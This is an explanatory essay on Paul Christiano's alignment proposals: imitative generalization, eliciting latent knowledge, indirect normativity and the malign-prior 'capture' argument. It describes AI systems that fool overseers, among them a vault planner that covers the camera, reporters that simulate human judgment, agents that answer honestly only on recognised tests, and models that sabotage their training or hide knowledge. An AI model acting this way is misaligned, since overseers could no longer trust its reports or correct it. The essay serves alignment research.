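This is a good answer if the search raises the score honestly, but it can also raise the score by misleading people. In the dog example, a passage that tricked people into finding the snow guide 1,000 times more plausible would add about 10 bits and cancel the better guide's lead. Christiano also suggested having people propose changes to z and training a model to imitate their proposals. That would rule out many strange texts, but the model would be another predictor used in place of people, and an agent could capture it.

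The fast model could be captured as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reader, imagined a model that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N new questions. If each answer has a 1 in 10N chance of being catastrophic, the model has about a 90% chance of finishing training without a catastrophic answer and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees good behavior only on average and needs a separate defense against rare failures. He thought it was still progress, because without the right prior, developers would not know which answers to train for.

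Barnes similarly argues that if people can check any answer, they no longer have to fear that a model is misleading them on every question beyond their reach, only that it might betray them rarely or at random. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, however, quotes Shah's view that a model rewarded for generalising as people do might still seek power and imitate people only to get it. It adds that real cases never come from exactly the same source as the training sample, since a model might notice the date or work out that developers can no longer change it.

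### Poor human priors and high costs

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that people are very bad at judging how likely even simple statements are, and that this is the main reason they need science. Barnes answered that science mostly supplies more data, and that scientists still need a prior to choose the simple theories from the infinitely many that fit any set of results. She also argued that nobody has a better prior than the best judgment of people with amplification. If those people concluded that a network's prior was better than theirs, they could adopt it.

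Data can correct a poor human prior only if the data distinguish between the hypotheses. Suppose people wrongly considered the snow guide 1,000 times more plausible than the description of the dog. If D contained three huskies on grass, and the snow guide led people to give each correct label a probability of only 5%, those photographs would favour the description by about 12.7 bits, more than enough to outweigh the error. Without such photographs in D, the error would carry over into D*. Barnes's last point also assumes that people can recognise a better prior.

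Inefficiency may be the larger obstacle. Christiano wrote that the search for z has to be nearly as easy as training an ordinary network on D, and that it looked harder. Even if the search worked, the simple version would forecast like someone who had read a few pages of advice, and a person who had practised on D for years would do better. Barnes mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Writing everything it has learned as text would be hopelessly inefficient, and people would not understand the result.

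Ngo suggested an approach that sounds easier, in which one system is trained to predict the future and explain its reasoning, and is penalised for explanations that seem suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing would force the explanation to match the reasoning behind the prediction. In her scheme, people have to make the predictions themselves, using z, so an explanation that leaves out the important part gets a low score.

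### Related experiments and later uses

In the 2021 interview, Barnes said nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, only impractical versions that would do roughly the right thing. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole scheme since then, though some experiments are relevant to parts of it.

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a system whose hypotheses are sentences in ordinary language. The system translates each sentence into Python to measure how well it fits some examples, and the researchers adjusted its prior over sentences to match human judgments. This supports the idea that a prior over written hypotheses can be learned from people. However, the people in the study never had to write or examine the sentences, so the result provides little evidence about whether they could judge a long or manipulative z.

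Other work supports Christiano's diagnosis more than his remedy. *New paper shows truthfulness & instruction-following don't generalize by default* presents GENIES, a benchmark of 15 difficult shifts between the data used to tune a language model and the data used to test it. The best method beat a standard form of fine-tuning by only 8%, and the two tied on the most extreme shifts. Truthfulness correlates with many other patterns in the training data, and ordinary training doesn't reliably teach a model the pattern developers want.

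*Notes on Learning the Prior* leaves open whether to give up on the scheme and work directly on interpreting networks. Irving replied that he doubted people could ever understand a model's statistical knowledge without some simplifying assumption. Safety would then require that the assumption leave out very little, or that people restrict the model to acting on knowledge they can interpret. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center, keeps imitative generalization for a narrower purpose. If a predictor contains a second learning process, people might use the method to identify that process and question it directly.

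## Eliciting latent knowledge

In imitative generalization, people make the predictions. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a December 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, instead considers developers who already have a powerful predictor but do not understand how it works. The problem is how to train such a system to tell people what it has represented about the world, including things they cannot observe.

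### The vault

The report's main example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI runs it. The AI's predictor takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. Its planner compares many sequences and carries out the one whose forecast footage people would rate highest.

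Some action sequences stop thieves, while others let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the footage looks just as good. Suppose the best plan for protecting the diamond has a 99% chance of producing footage of a diamond on its pedestal, and covering the lens with a picture has a 99.9% chance. The planner covers the lens because it compares plans only by their footage.

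Extra cameras would help, but a capable planner might find a way around those too. But the predictor must have represented the picture somewhere, or it could not have forecast an unchanged view after the theft. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and then rely on it when people cannot tell what happened.

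### Two reporters that fit the same data

To see what this training might produce, the three authors assume that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows, with rules for how likely each value of a variable is given the variables that point to it. Given the values of the observed variables, the net gives probabilities for the rest. Real systems are more complicated, but a method that fails in this simple case is not safe to rely on in general.

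The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Both nets include the footage and the vault's actions.

A direct translator infers the human's variables from the predictor's. To find the diamond, it searches the points in space for one that contains a diamond. A human simulator copies only the footage and the actions into the human's net, then infers what a person would conclude from them. The table shows how each would answer the question about the pedestal.

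| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photo over the lens | A hand, then a photo | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind a perfect image | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, so both reporters get a perfect score on them. The reporters would answer the last case differently, but people would label it "yes", so adding it to the training data would reward the human simulator. As with the mislabelled malamute, any predictable human mistake favours a system that predicts people.

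Better labels can reduce this advantage. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests penalizing an answer only when a person is sure that another is better, having a second AI point out ways the person could be wrong, and rechecking examples that have an unusually large effect on training. But even with perfect labels, the two reporters would score equally well, so which one training produces would depend on the sort of program the training method favours, just as program length alone determined which of the matching human models was selected in the 2012 proposal.

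### Attempts to find better data

Christiano, Cotra and Xu test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where the method would produce a bad reporter. They want a method that works however the predictor thinks, so the situation does not have to be likely.

In one round, a human operator runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses flaw 9, while an observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer, while a direct translator gives the right one.

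The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons more carefully than any observer, but still within the human's net. The reporter checks for all 100 flaws and finds number 9. It fails only later, when the AI running the vault exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

AI assistants could teach people more, for example through amplification or debate. But training a network to predict well might take much less computing than making the same knowledge understandable to people, so people might still lack some of the predictor's knowledge. Imitative generalization might give people the predictor's model of the world, but the best model might not contain anything they recognise as a diamond.

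### Penalties for complexity and computation

If data cannot separate the two reporters, developers could try to make the human simulator harder to learn by penalising complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator only needs to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, so the penalty might favour the honest translator. In an invented example, the human model takes 1 million bits, while a translator that defines 1,000 concepts at 100 bits each takes only 100,000 bits.

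The counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are very different from ours. If it represents the room as atoms, or as the physical fields underlying atoms, each definition might take 5,000 bits. The translator then needs 5 million bits, while the simulator still needs 1 million. Developers could train a reporter for a single question, so the translator needs only one definition. But there is no obvious limit to how long one definition could be.

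The three authors make this more precise using a world that runs on the Game of Life. Its inhabitants see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its length grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The inhabitants' own description of the object grows more slowly. For large enough objects, simulating the inhabitants could therefore be simpler than translating for them.

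A penalty for computation looks more promising. The simulator has to run inference in the human's net for every question, while the translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already computed. But looking them up could also take a lot of computation. In a predictor with 10^13 variables, a translator that examines 1% of them, at 100 operations each, needs 10^13 operations. If simulating a person takes 10^12, the simulator needs a tenth as many.

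This counterexample is weaker, because human reasoning does not always take a fixed amount of work. Working out the contents of an encrypted message can be practically impossible, for example, but asking about them would not help because the predictor could not answer either. Developers would need questions that are hard to answer from the footage but easy to answer from the predictor's conclusions, and the three authors had no general method for writing them. They still considered this the most promising option up to that point.

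*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalizing a reporter for using the predictor's later calculations. The predictor computes the forecast footage last, and an honest reporter should not need it. But this penalty could fail if a robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has represented the rigged camera, a reporter can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, although the robber may not have taken it yet. A reporter that stops early to save computation could therefore answer that the diamond is safe.

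Another test is to change the predictor and see whether the reporter still gives sensible answers. The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this to playing a recording in Japanese to someone who claims to be translating Chinese. A direct translator should produce nonsense with an unfamiliar predictor, while a simulator should still give sensible answers because it needs only the footage. The breaker counters with a simulator that checks whether it has the original predictor and produces nonsense if it does not.

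In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ideas. Some entries relied on a human simulator containing a model of a person, which should be useful for other tasks that involve predicting people. According to the Center's *ELK prize results*, a scrambled simulator defeats these proposals because it could still be simpler and faster than a direct translator, but nobody could easily extract a useful human model from it.

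### How this differs from capture

A human simulator answers as a person would after watching the footage, so it makes the same mistakes, even if it has no goals of its own. A reporter controlled by an agent with its own goals could answer correctly even when people are fooled, and lie only when lying would serve those goals.

If a guard later discovered a convincing fake in the vault, developers could add the case to the training data, and a human simulator would lose its perfect score. But an agent that recognised the case as a test could answer it honestly and keep its score. The human simulator would be a problem even if no program contained an agent, and it does not depend on civilisations in other universes or on unusual features of a prior.

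The human simulator is dangerous mainly in combination with a planner, which searches for plans that get good answers and may therefore find one that fools people. Human simulators and malign priors both arise as problems because several programs fit every answer that people can check. The human simulator is the more ordinary problem, and a method that cannot exclude it is unlikely to exclude an agent that is trying to pass the same tests.

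### Learners and optimizers inside the predictor

Christiano began with a problem more like capture. According to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, he worried that training might produce a "competent consequentialist", an agent that chooses actions for their results. He hoped to use imitative generalization to learn what such an agent knows without creating it. But if the agent cared about something simple in terms of its own model of the world, people who had that model might still be unable to tell whether its plans were dangerous. This led him to the problem of translating between the two nets.

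The agent reappears in the report's harder cases. In one, the predictor trains another model while it runs. For example, after identifying the objects in the vault, it might build a smaller, faster model of how they interact. That model has latent knowledge of its own, and the reporter needs a way to extract it. The reporter could do this honestly, or it could train a second reporter to answer as a person would, which would make the second reporter a human simulator too.

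In another case, the predictor contains a model of the world and uses it to choose the calculations it predicts will reduce its training loss. A capable enough optimizer of this kind could probably detect when a situation could not have come from the training data. Its answers in that situation would no longer affect its loss, and they might become very strange.

This is close to predictor capture, because the system predicts well in order to achieve something and can recognise when that reason no longer applies. The remaining difference is that the agent in a captured predictor has a plan for the world, while an optimizer that cares only about its training loss does not. Developers could not tell the two apart from the behaviour they observe.

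Besides using imitative generalization to question the inner model, Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest two tentative responses. Developers could require a "certificate" with each answer, evidence that the inner system also used an honest method. Alternatively, a good enough solution for the outer system might also work unchanged for the inner one, though they were sceptical. They could not say whether translation was 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%. They thought their practical suggestions would almost certainly fail for large models that contain optimizers.

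In *Mundane solutions to exotic problems*, Christiano explains why he still thought one solution might cover both problems. Suppose a malicious model understands its own training well enough to sabotage it, by behaving badly whenever training moves towards a safer version. If developers had a question-answerer that knew everything the model knew, like a universal overseer, they could ask it how to score that behaviour, and its answer would take the sabotage into account. But this only works if the question-answerer is honest and has not been captured.

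### A definition of utility from narrow questions

The report also has a section called "Indirect normativity: defining a utility function", which presents a new version of indirect normativity. This version assumes that developers have already solved the problem of honest reporting, but only for "narrow" questions, which people already understand and which have clear answers, such as whether someone is alive or whether the person on camera is really there.

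The limits of narrow questions can be subtle. If tiny machines in Bob's brain influence which random number he names, the AI can acceptably attribute his answer to chance, because people do not understand the normal process in that much detail either. But if the machines make him say that Paris is the capital of France, the AI would be wrong to report that he remembered it from school.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses narrow answers to help a person choose which future version of themselves should make later decisions. The AI imagines many possible futures, and the person asks about the versions of themselves who would exist tomorrow. In one future the AI locks the door and the person has dinner, and in another it leaves the door open and they miss a meal. The person makes this smaller choice because narrow answers are not enough to judge how good the distant future will be, which might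 require ideas nobody has yet.

Call the chosen person H1. They choose H2 in the same way, H2 chooses H3, and so on:

H(n+1) = the person to whom H(n) would most like to delegate, among those in the futures the AI is considering.

After a long chain of delegates, the AI takes the action that it predicts the final person would like best. Each person can delegate to a later version of themselves or, if they are about to die or trust another person's judgment more, to somebody else. In a more realistic version, each person chooses among probability distributions over delegates and also says how much they like what is happening in the world.

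The AI mainly needs to keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and let them decide later how to use them. It does not need to predict what the final person will believe about ethics. An AI that can seek power for itself should also be able to work out that people in the future would not want to be powerless. The argument assumes that safety is compatible with gaining influence, that people are willing to wait for answers, and that both people and the AI can reason sensibly about the arrangement.

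Small risks could add up over many choices. A person making one choice a day would make about 36,500 in a century. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving control to somebody unsuitable, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 31%. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reply that life without AI carries the same risk, because people's choices today always affect who they will be tomorrow.

Manipulation is harder to deal with. Suppose someone who wants more paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement so cleverly that a viewer decides, five years later, to spend their life making paperclips. Narrow questions would not reveal anything wrong on any particular day. The proposed remedy is to compare the viewer with versions of themselves who saw other advertisements. If the viewer had no preference about which advertisement to watch, and almost all the other versions dislike the paperclip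 future, the viewer's unusual conclusion should count for little.

This remedy can also fail. If most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, the average version of a person would be mad, and a sane one would look like the exception. The AI would have to give more weight to conditions that people are adapted to. It would also have to answer questions about events that never happened, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says this may require more than honest reporting.

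The AI should not be able to score well by making people easy to please. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that people in one possible future should judge another, with the AI telling them what happens there. The AI could then not raise a future's score by changing the minds of the people in it.

The table compares this construction with Christiano's 2012 definition.

| | 2012 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
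| Who deliberates | One modelled person and any company they create | A chain of people in predicted futures |
| Where they do it | An imaginary computer with unlimited power | The ordinary world, under an AI's protection |
| How the human model is chosen | The shortest program that matches a record | Training produces a predictor that represents people |
| What people judge along the way | Nothing the designers specify | Whom to trust with the next decision |

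The 2021 version keeps the central idea that an AI can pursue the result of a long human deliberation before anyone knows that result. But real people live through the early steps of the deliberation, so they can compare some of the AI's predictions with what happens.

A predictor still stands in for a human from H1 onwards, because nobody can question a person who does not exist yet. An agent that controlled this predictor could invent delegates who approved of its plans. The construction rules this out only by assuming that the AI already answers honestly.

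Christiano has separately described a simpler use for honest answers. The Center hopes to train AI systems to take actions that people like. When the overseers know everything the model knows, this is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings train the model. When the model knows more, its honest answers can give them the facts they lack. Someone who rates a plan for the vault highly after watching the footage would lower the rating on learning that a picture covers the camera lens.

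This is closer to the approval-directed agents of 2014 than to a definition of all value, and it needs no chain of delegates. A reader worried that such an AI might lock in desires that people wish they did not have. Christiano answered that he would be happy if AI gave people time and safety to work out what they want while keeping their options open. He did not intend it to replace people's own decisions about how to reflect.

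### What feedback can guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of the vault problem. In its example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports include temperature, rainfall and wind, but not sunshine. The AI may be able to infer whether the sun was shining, but the developers have no measurement to check its answer against, so their feedback cannot depend directly on the truth.

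The proof concerns agents that perform as well as possible on the training objective, however their circumstances change. An agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict can meet this standard just as an honest agent can. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

The theorem does not show how often real training produces a human simulator. It also does not rule out methods that favour one internal process over another, as the report's penalties are meant to do. Its main practical lesson is that developers who want a guarantee need to use something besides the answers.

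### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Language models often contain information that they do not report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work on "quirky" models, in which a linear probe (a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity) recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. The new method trains a second personality inside the model to reveal the main personality's latent knowledge. Because both are part of the same model, the second can use that knowledge directly, without an outside program to decode it.

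*MechELK* (2026) locates parts of a model's internal activity that seem to carry knowledge, changes them to test whether they affect the answer, and then uses them to bring the knowledge out. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases in which the model's answer was wrong or evasive. That rate is useful for an audit but too low for the vault, where a planner could choose plans from the remaining 21.7%.

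Sometimes much simpler methods work. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then had another AI try to discover the secret with various tools. The most effective methods involved writing the start of the model's reply and letting it continue, which often revealed the knowledge it had denied having.

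Because the researchers planted the secrets in this experiment, they could check every guess. In the report's hardest cases, nobody knows the correct answer, and the model's knowledge may not match any human concept.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to change how a model generalizes. During training, the developers tell the model how good the oversight is, which varies from poor to good. When they use the model, they ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. They hope it will have learned to report more of the truth as oversight improves. But it could instead learn to imitate better and better human judges, and so remain a human simulator, though a more sophisticated one.

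### Explanations that no person has to read

The Alignment Research Center has mostly moved on from the report's proposals. In late 2022, it took up a different question, set out in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would explain why the predictor normally forecasts footage of a diamond, rather than translate its concept of one. The explanation might be that the predictor treats objects as basic things that stay where they are, or that it calculates how light reflects from atoms. If a new forecast showed a diamond for a different reason, such as a picture over the lens, a detector would raise an alarm without needing a definition of a diamond.

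By the time it published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the Alignment Research Center was working on "heuristic explanations", which account for a network's behaviour without rigorously proving it. In an experiment on small language models, a method inspired by this idea estimated the probability of rare outputs better than random sampling, but not better than methods that search for inputs that cause those outputs.

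The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set a more specific goal for the work. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10^-18, so researchers would need about 10^18 random tests to estimate it directly. If they understood this structure, they could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million tests in total.

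The explanation could be as large and unreadable to people as the network itself, provided an algorithm could use it. The algorithm must also have a structural reason for any conclusion about untested inputs. If a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2^n possible inputs, sampling suggests that it always outputs 1. Without an explanation for the pattern, and starting from an estimate of zero, the Center's algorithm would estimate an average output of only 100/2^n. This caution matters for capture because an agent that behaves well whenever somebody checks would not earn trust in unchecked cases.

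The Alignment Research Center has methods that match or beat sampling on some mathematical problems and on networks with random weights. In 2026, it launched a public contest to improve them. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the methods must account for. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of the Center's researchers describes a plan to record this structure as it forms, since a finished network might be too scrambled to analyse. The researcher also says that anomaly detection is mostly a low priority for now, and that nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture.

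Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and presents the Center's work as a backup. That work depends on two hypotheses. He thinks the first, that every regular pattern in a computation has a good explanation, is very likely. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour by training. He puts the chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

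Even a complete success would not settle what the AI should aim for. The researcher who described the plan to monitor training favours a "more local" form of indirect normativity, in which an AI keeps its user safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future self. This approach closely resembles the first links of the 2021 chain. The Center has spent very little time on this approach recently, and the researcher considers it the most neglected part of the agenda.

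## Did fear of capture cause the change?

Christiano's later schemes give people far more chances to catch a false prediction than his 2012 definition did, which makes a captured predictor easier to expose. He may have changed direction for that reason, but the same checks also catch ordinary mistakes, and a scheme that people can train has other attractions. The dates of his writings, his own explanations, and the choices of other researchers who knew the argument help to show how much the fear of capture mattered.

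### The order of events

On 15 December 2011, Christiano first warned that a stronger agent might control the simplest description of a person. His definition of value by a modelled human, which relies on such a description, followed on 21 April 2012. The full argument about the universal prior came much later, in 2016 according to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a sceptical post by a later reader. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Malign Prior Arguments*, lists explanations and replies from 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2025.

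| Date | Scheme | Statement of the capture worry |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | | A stronger agent could control the simplest description of a person |
| April 2012 | Value defined by a modelled human | |
| 2013 | | A reader's argument about blackmail, which Christiano considers serious |
| December 2014 | Approval-directed agents | A program that mimics the overseer, in a list of mostly obscure risks |
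| About 2015 | Approval learned from human ratings | Simulated copies could distort an AI's predictions |
| Early 2016 | HCH | |
| November 2016 | | The full argument about the universal prior |
| 2018 | Experiments with iterated amplification | Vlad Mikulik's explanation of the 2016 argument |
| 2020 | Learning the prior | Capture as one of two reasons for the scheme; Xu's longer account |
| December 2021 | Eliciting latent knowledge | Optimizers inside the predictor, among the hardest cases |

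Christiano knew about the danger of capture before he published the 2012 definition, and he published the full argument almost two years after proposing approval-directed agents. These dates rule out the simplest story, that he proposed the definition, discovered capture, and then looked for something safer. But his worry could still have grown between 2012 and 2014, because the mimicking program on his 2014 list shows that he had the main mechanism by then, well before he published the full argument.

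His next choice is harder to reconcile with that explanation. In 2014 he thought learning approval from examples was especially likely to suffer from an impostor, and he would not have used it when the stakes were high. About a year later, in an essay on Arbital, he called supervised learning, which trains a system on examples people have labelled, his "preferred approach". If his main aim had been to escape capture, he would probably not have chosen the version he had considered most exposed to it.

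The events of 2020 fit the capture explanation much better. By then, Christiano had published the full argument and other people had discussed it. He then proposed a way to replace the prior and gave the argument as one of his reasons.

### Christiano's answer to Wei Dai

The most direct account of what was wrong with the 2012 definition comes from an exchange about the latent-knowledge report. Wei Dai, who had criticised the 2012 definition when it appeared, asked Christiano which of its problems the report's new definition of utility was meant to solve.

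Christiano's "basic" concern was that an AI could be able to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He credited Dai with pointing this out at the time. His other, "more minor" concern was that the definition relies on hypothetical people who are very unlike real ones. They might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

The new definition relies on easy predictions about people and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would need to make anyway. Christiano also wanted to use only the kinds of answers that a realistic method for honest reporting could obtain. The 2012 definition depends on a mathematical object far too complex for people to work out directly. To say anything useful about it, someone has to argue that the hypothetical human behaves like a real one. Christiano thought that if people with AI assistants have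 to make that argument, developers might as well ask directly how those people reason.

He hoped that no delegate in the 2021 chain could tell that they were not a real person. Otherwise, a delegate might decide that no AI would actually create the world around them, and conclude that they existed only to work out a utility function.

Dai doubted that the new version fully avoided the old difficulties. He argued that a chain of delegates might lead to a future the AI considers very unlikely, and that an AI can gain power without being good at predicting such futures. Christiano answered that he wanted to delegate only to people very similar to those who would really exist. He was "scared about very alien humans", partly because an AI would find them hard to reason about.

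Dai also asked how anyone could get advice about the present from a distant delegate who was busy with their own life. One could copy the delegate into a virtual environment and explain the situation, but that would bring back the strange hypothetical. Christiano preferred to ask each person only what they wanted their own future to look like. If the AI could not provide that future, it would consider a different path from an earlier point. He did not think the strongest form of this idea would work. A later delegate might notice a past mistake and keep quiet, because correcting it would mean the delegate never existed.

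Christiano did not mention capture in this exchange. Suppose he would have left it out 30% of the time if it had been his decisive reason, and 90% of the time if it had not. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that capture was decisive should then lower that to 25%.

The 30% estimate is probably too low. Dai asked how the 2021 definition improved on the 2012 one, not why Christiano had turned to approval-direction in 2014. The 2021 definition also assumes that the AI already answers honestly, which rules out a captured predictor. Christiano therefore had little reason to list protection from capture as one of its advantages. If there was a 60% chance that he would leave capture out even if it had been decisive, the probability falls only to 40%.

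### An earlier argument about blackmail

*An argument against indirect normativity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is better evidence of a worry about distant agents. Its author had found a new objection to the 2012 definition and discussed it with Christiano, who agreed it was serious. The post does not explain the objection because LessWrong banned discussion of "basilisks" at the time. These are scenarios in which merely thinking about a powerful agent gives it a reason to threaten you. The author expected anyone who understood both ideas to see the connection within about five minutes.

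The replies discuss blackmail. The modelled person has enough time and computing power to think about distant agents in great detail, and one of those agents might threaten to do something terrible unless the person submits the number it wants. Unlike predictor capture, this can happen even if the human model is perfectly faithful, because the agent needs only a threat that the person believes rather than a program shorter than the person's.

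Yudkowsky accepted that blackmail could give a remote attacker control of an AI, but said that this risk applied to many designs, "indirectly normative or otherwise". Another reader argued that the modelled researchers could notice any problem that people can notice now, and so could refuse to bargain before they were ready. A third reader thought the objection was too speculative to be the biggest problem with Christiano's proposal.

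A critic who had raised blackmail as an objection to the 2012 definition later asked about ALBA, an early form of iterated amplification. Christiano remembered the original problem as "mostly psychological". He thought that if people were rational, an AI with the 2012 goal would be about as vulnerable to blackmail as its designers, but that the hypothetical was so long and strange that the person in it might stop behaving sensibly. ALBA depends only on predictions of how people behave in the real world, which seemed to him to deal with the narrow version of the objection.

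The critic replied that predicting a person seemed much like putting a person in a hypothetical. Christiano agreed that ALBA had the same problem. Questions can get stranger at each level down the tree, so a person deep in the tree might reasonably conclude they were in a simulation. He admitted he had not thought about this explicitly. If he had designed the scheme to escape this kind of influence, he would almost certainly have considered it.

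He did see a way to fix the problem. People could have a button that means "This is weird, I'm probably in a simulation", and developers could deliberately collect situations in which people would press it. If people would press it in only one situation in a million, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain no such situations, but developers who could find them could include 100. Real people would then experience these situations during training, so being in one would give a person no extra reason to think they were simulated. Nobody could do this for the 2012 definition, because no real person can have the unlimited computer it describes.

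### Feedback and the pull of machine learning

Most of Christiano's other explanations concern whether people could build a system and correct its mistakes. In 2014 he objected to full indirect normativity mainly on practical grounds. A year later, he wrote on Arbital that supervised learning would create some new difficulties. An AI might design its proposals to distort the judgment of anyone who looked at them, and people could reflect for only about a week on each decision, which might not be enough.

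His third concern was that simulated copies of a system might outnumber the real one and distort its predictions. He added that many actors might want to influence a powerful predictor if it took few resources. He was unsure how serious this problem was, but he clearly did not think supervised learning removed it.

Christiano treated the simulation problem mostly as an engineering difficulty. In Arbital's *We can imagine two regimes*, he claims that similar constraints arise for several "less weird" reasons. He thought developers could train such errors away and did not see them as a reason to give up on training.

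Christiano stated his preference for feedback most directly when he discussed a plan by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI agents. Kosoy wanted to infer a utility function from a model of a person. Christiano thought this should be "at best plan B", in case nobody could get an approach with more direct feedback to work. He also said that no known technique could build an AI to pursue such an abstractly defined utility function.

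In the same discussion, Taylor explained the advantage of feedback. Researchers who try to extract a person's values can't tell whether they got the wrong answer, so they have to choose the right decision theory and prior on the first attempt. But they can test short-term predictions of human behaviour against what people do, and a prior that is only somewhat wrong will probably be good enough. This is a reason to distrust priors even if no program contains an agent. Feedback would also expose some captured predictors, so a preference for it could come from fear of capture or from concern about wrong priors in general.

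Christiano also wanted aligned AI to be as useful as its competitors. In the 2018 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he imagines an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an incomprehensible argument about physics. People could approve the design and see what happens, or they could reject everything they do not understand and permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them.

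AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a summary of a 2019 conversation, compares his priorities with those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. Christiano cares more about keeping aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI, while MIRI is more willing to accept an AI with very narrow abilities. The summary also says that iterated amplification relies largely on systems that learn, though it might work with other kinds.

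Christiano's career moved in the same direction. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP in 2021, says Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team. Christiano says in the interview that he spent years mostly writing code before turning to work at a whiteboard.

This explains his work after 2015 better than it explains his first step away from the 2012 definition. In 2014 he was still wary of predictors that learn from examples, so his concerns about practicality and locking in mistakes came before his confidence in machine learning. Once he thought approval-direction could work with gradient descent, he had a much stronger reason to develop the trainable version.

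In the interview with Filan, Christiano also gives a reason for the 2020 turn that is unrelated to hostile agents. Amplification breaks a question into smaller ones, but breaking down "What is the height of the Eiffel Tower?" will not produce the answer, because someone has to go and look. A neural network picks up many such facts during training, and he wanted the written guide in imitative generalization to pass them on to people.

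But Christiano hoped that this guide would also be smaller than a "scheming AI" with the same knowledge, so that training would find the guide first. This applies the capture argument's comparison of program lengths to a neural network. In Christiano's description, the threat is a scheming AI that gradient descent might find, rather than a civilisation in another universe.

It is hard to infer how likely he thought this was, because a failure can shape his research even if he considers it improbable. He starts by imagining a way for an AI to try to kill everyone despite all known precautions, then looks for an algorithm that would prevent it. He tells Filan that he is "pretty lax" about whether these stories are plausible, because he hopes eventually to have an algorithm for which nobody can tell such a story.

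### Researchers who kept to formal definitions

Other people took capture seriously but continued to specify an AI's goals or its prior mathematically. If fear of capture were enough to make someone give up formal methods, these people should have given them up too.

In Kosoy's plan, the AI looks for the utility function that makes the person's behaviour look most intelligent. The plan does not need a virtual environment or a person who announces their conclusions. Suppose someone is 90% sure that homeopathy works and takes a homeopathic pill when rushed, but would choose conventional medicine after thinking enough about the evidence. The AI should infer that they want whichever treatment works, and attribute the hasty choice to a mistaken belief.

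She hoped researchers could train the AI on artificial agents with known goals and then apply what it had learned to humans. Christiano objected that humans are much more complex than any agents the researchers could generate, so he thought her approach depended on strong assumptions about how well the training would carry over.

The AI also needs a model of the person before it can infer anything. Kosoy warned that building one from observations requires care to avoid simulation warfare, and said her approach was quite similar to Christiano's in this respect. In her later "physicalist" theory, hypotheses describe the whole universe and the computations it runs, instead of predicting the data that reaches one AI. Such a hypothesis does not have to single out one camera or computer, the step that gives captured hypotheses much of their advantage in the original argument.

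This work continues. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* links to calls from February 2025 and January 2026 for people to train in Kosoy's research programme. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth credits conversations with her and others with helping to change his view in 2025.

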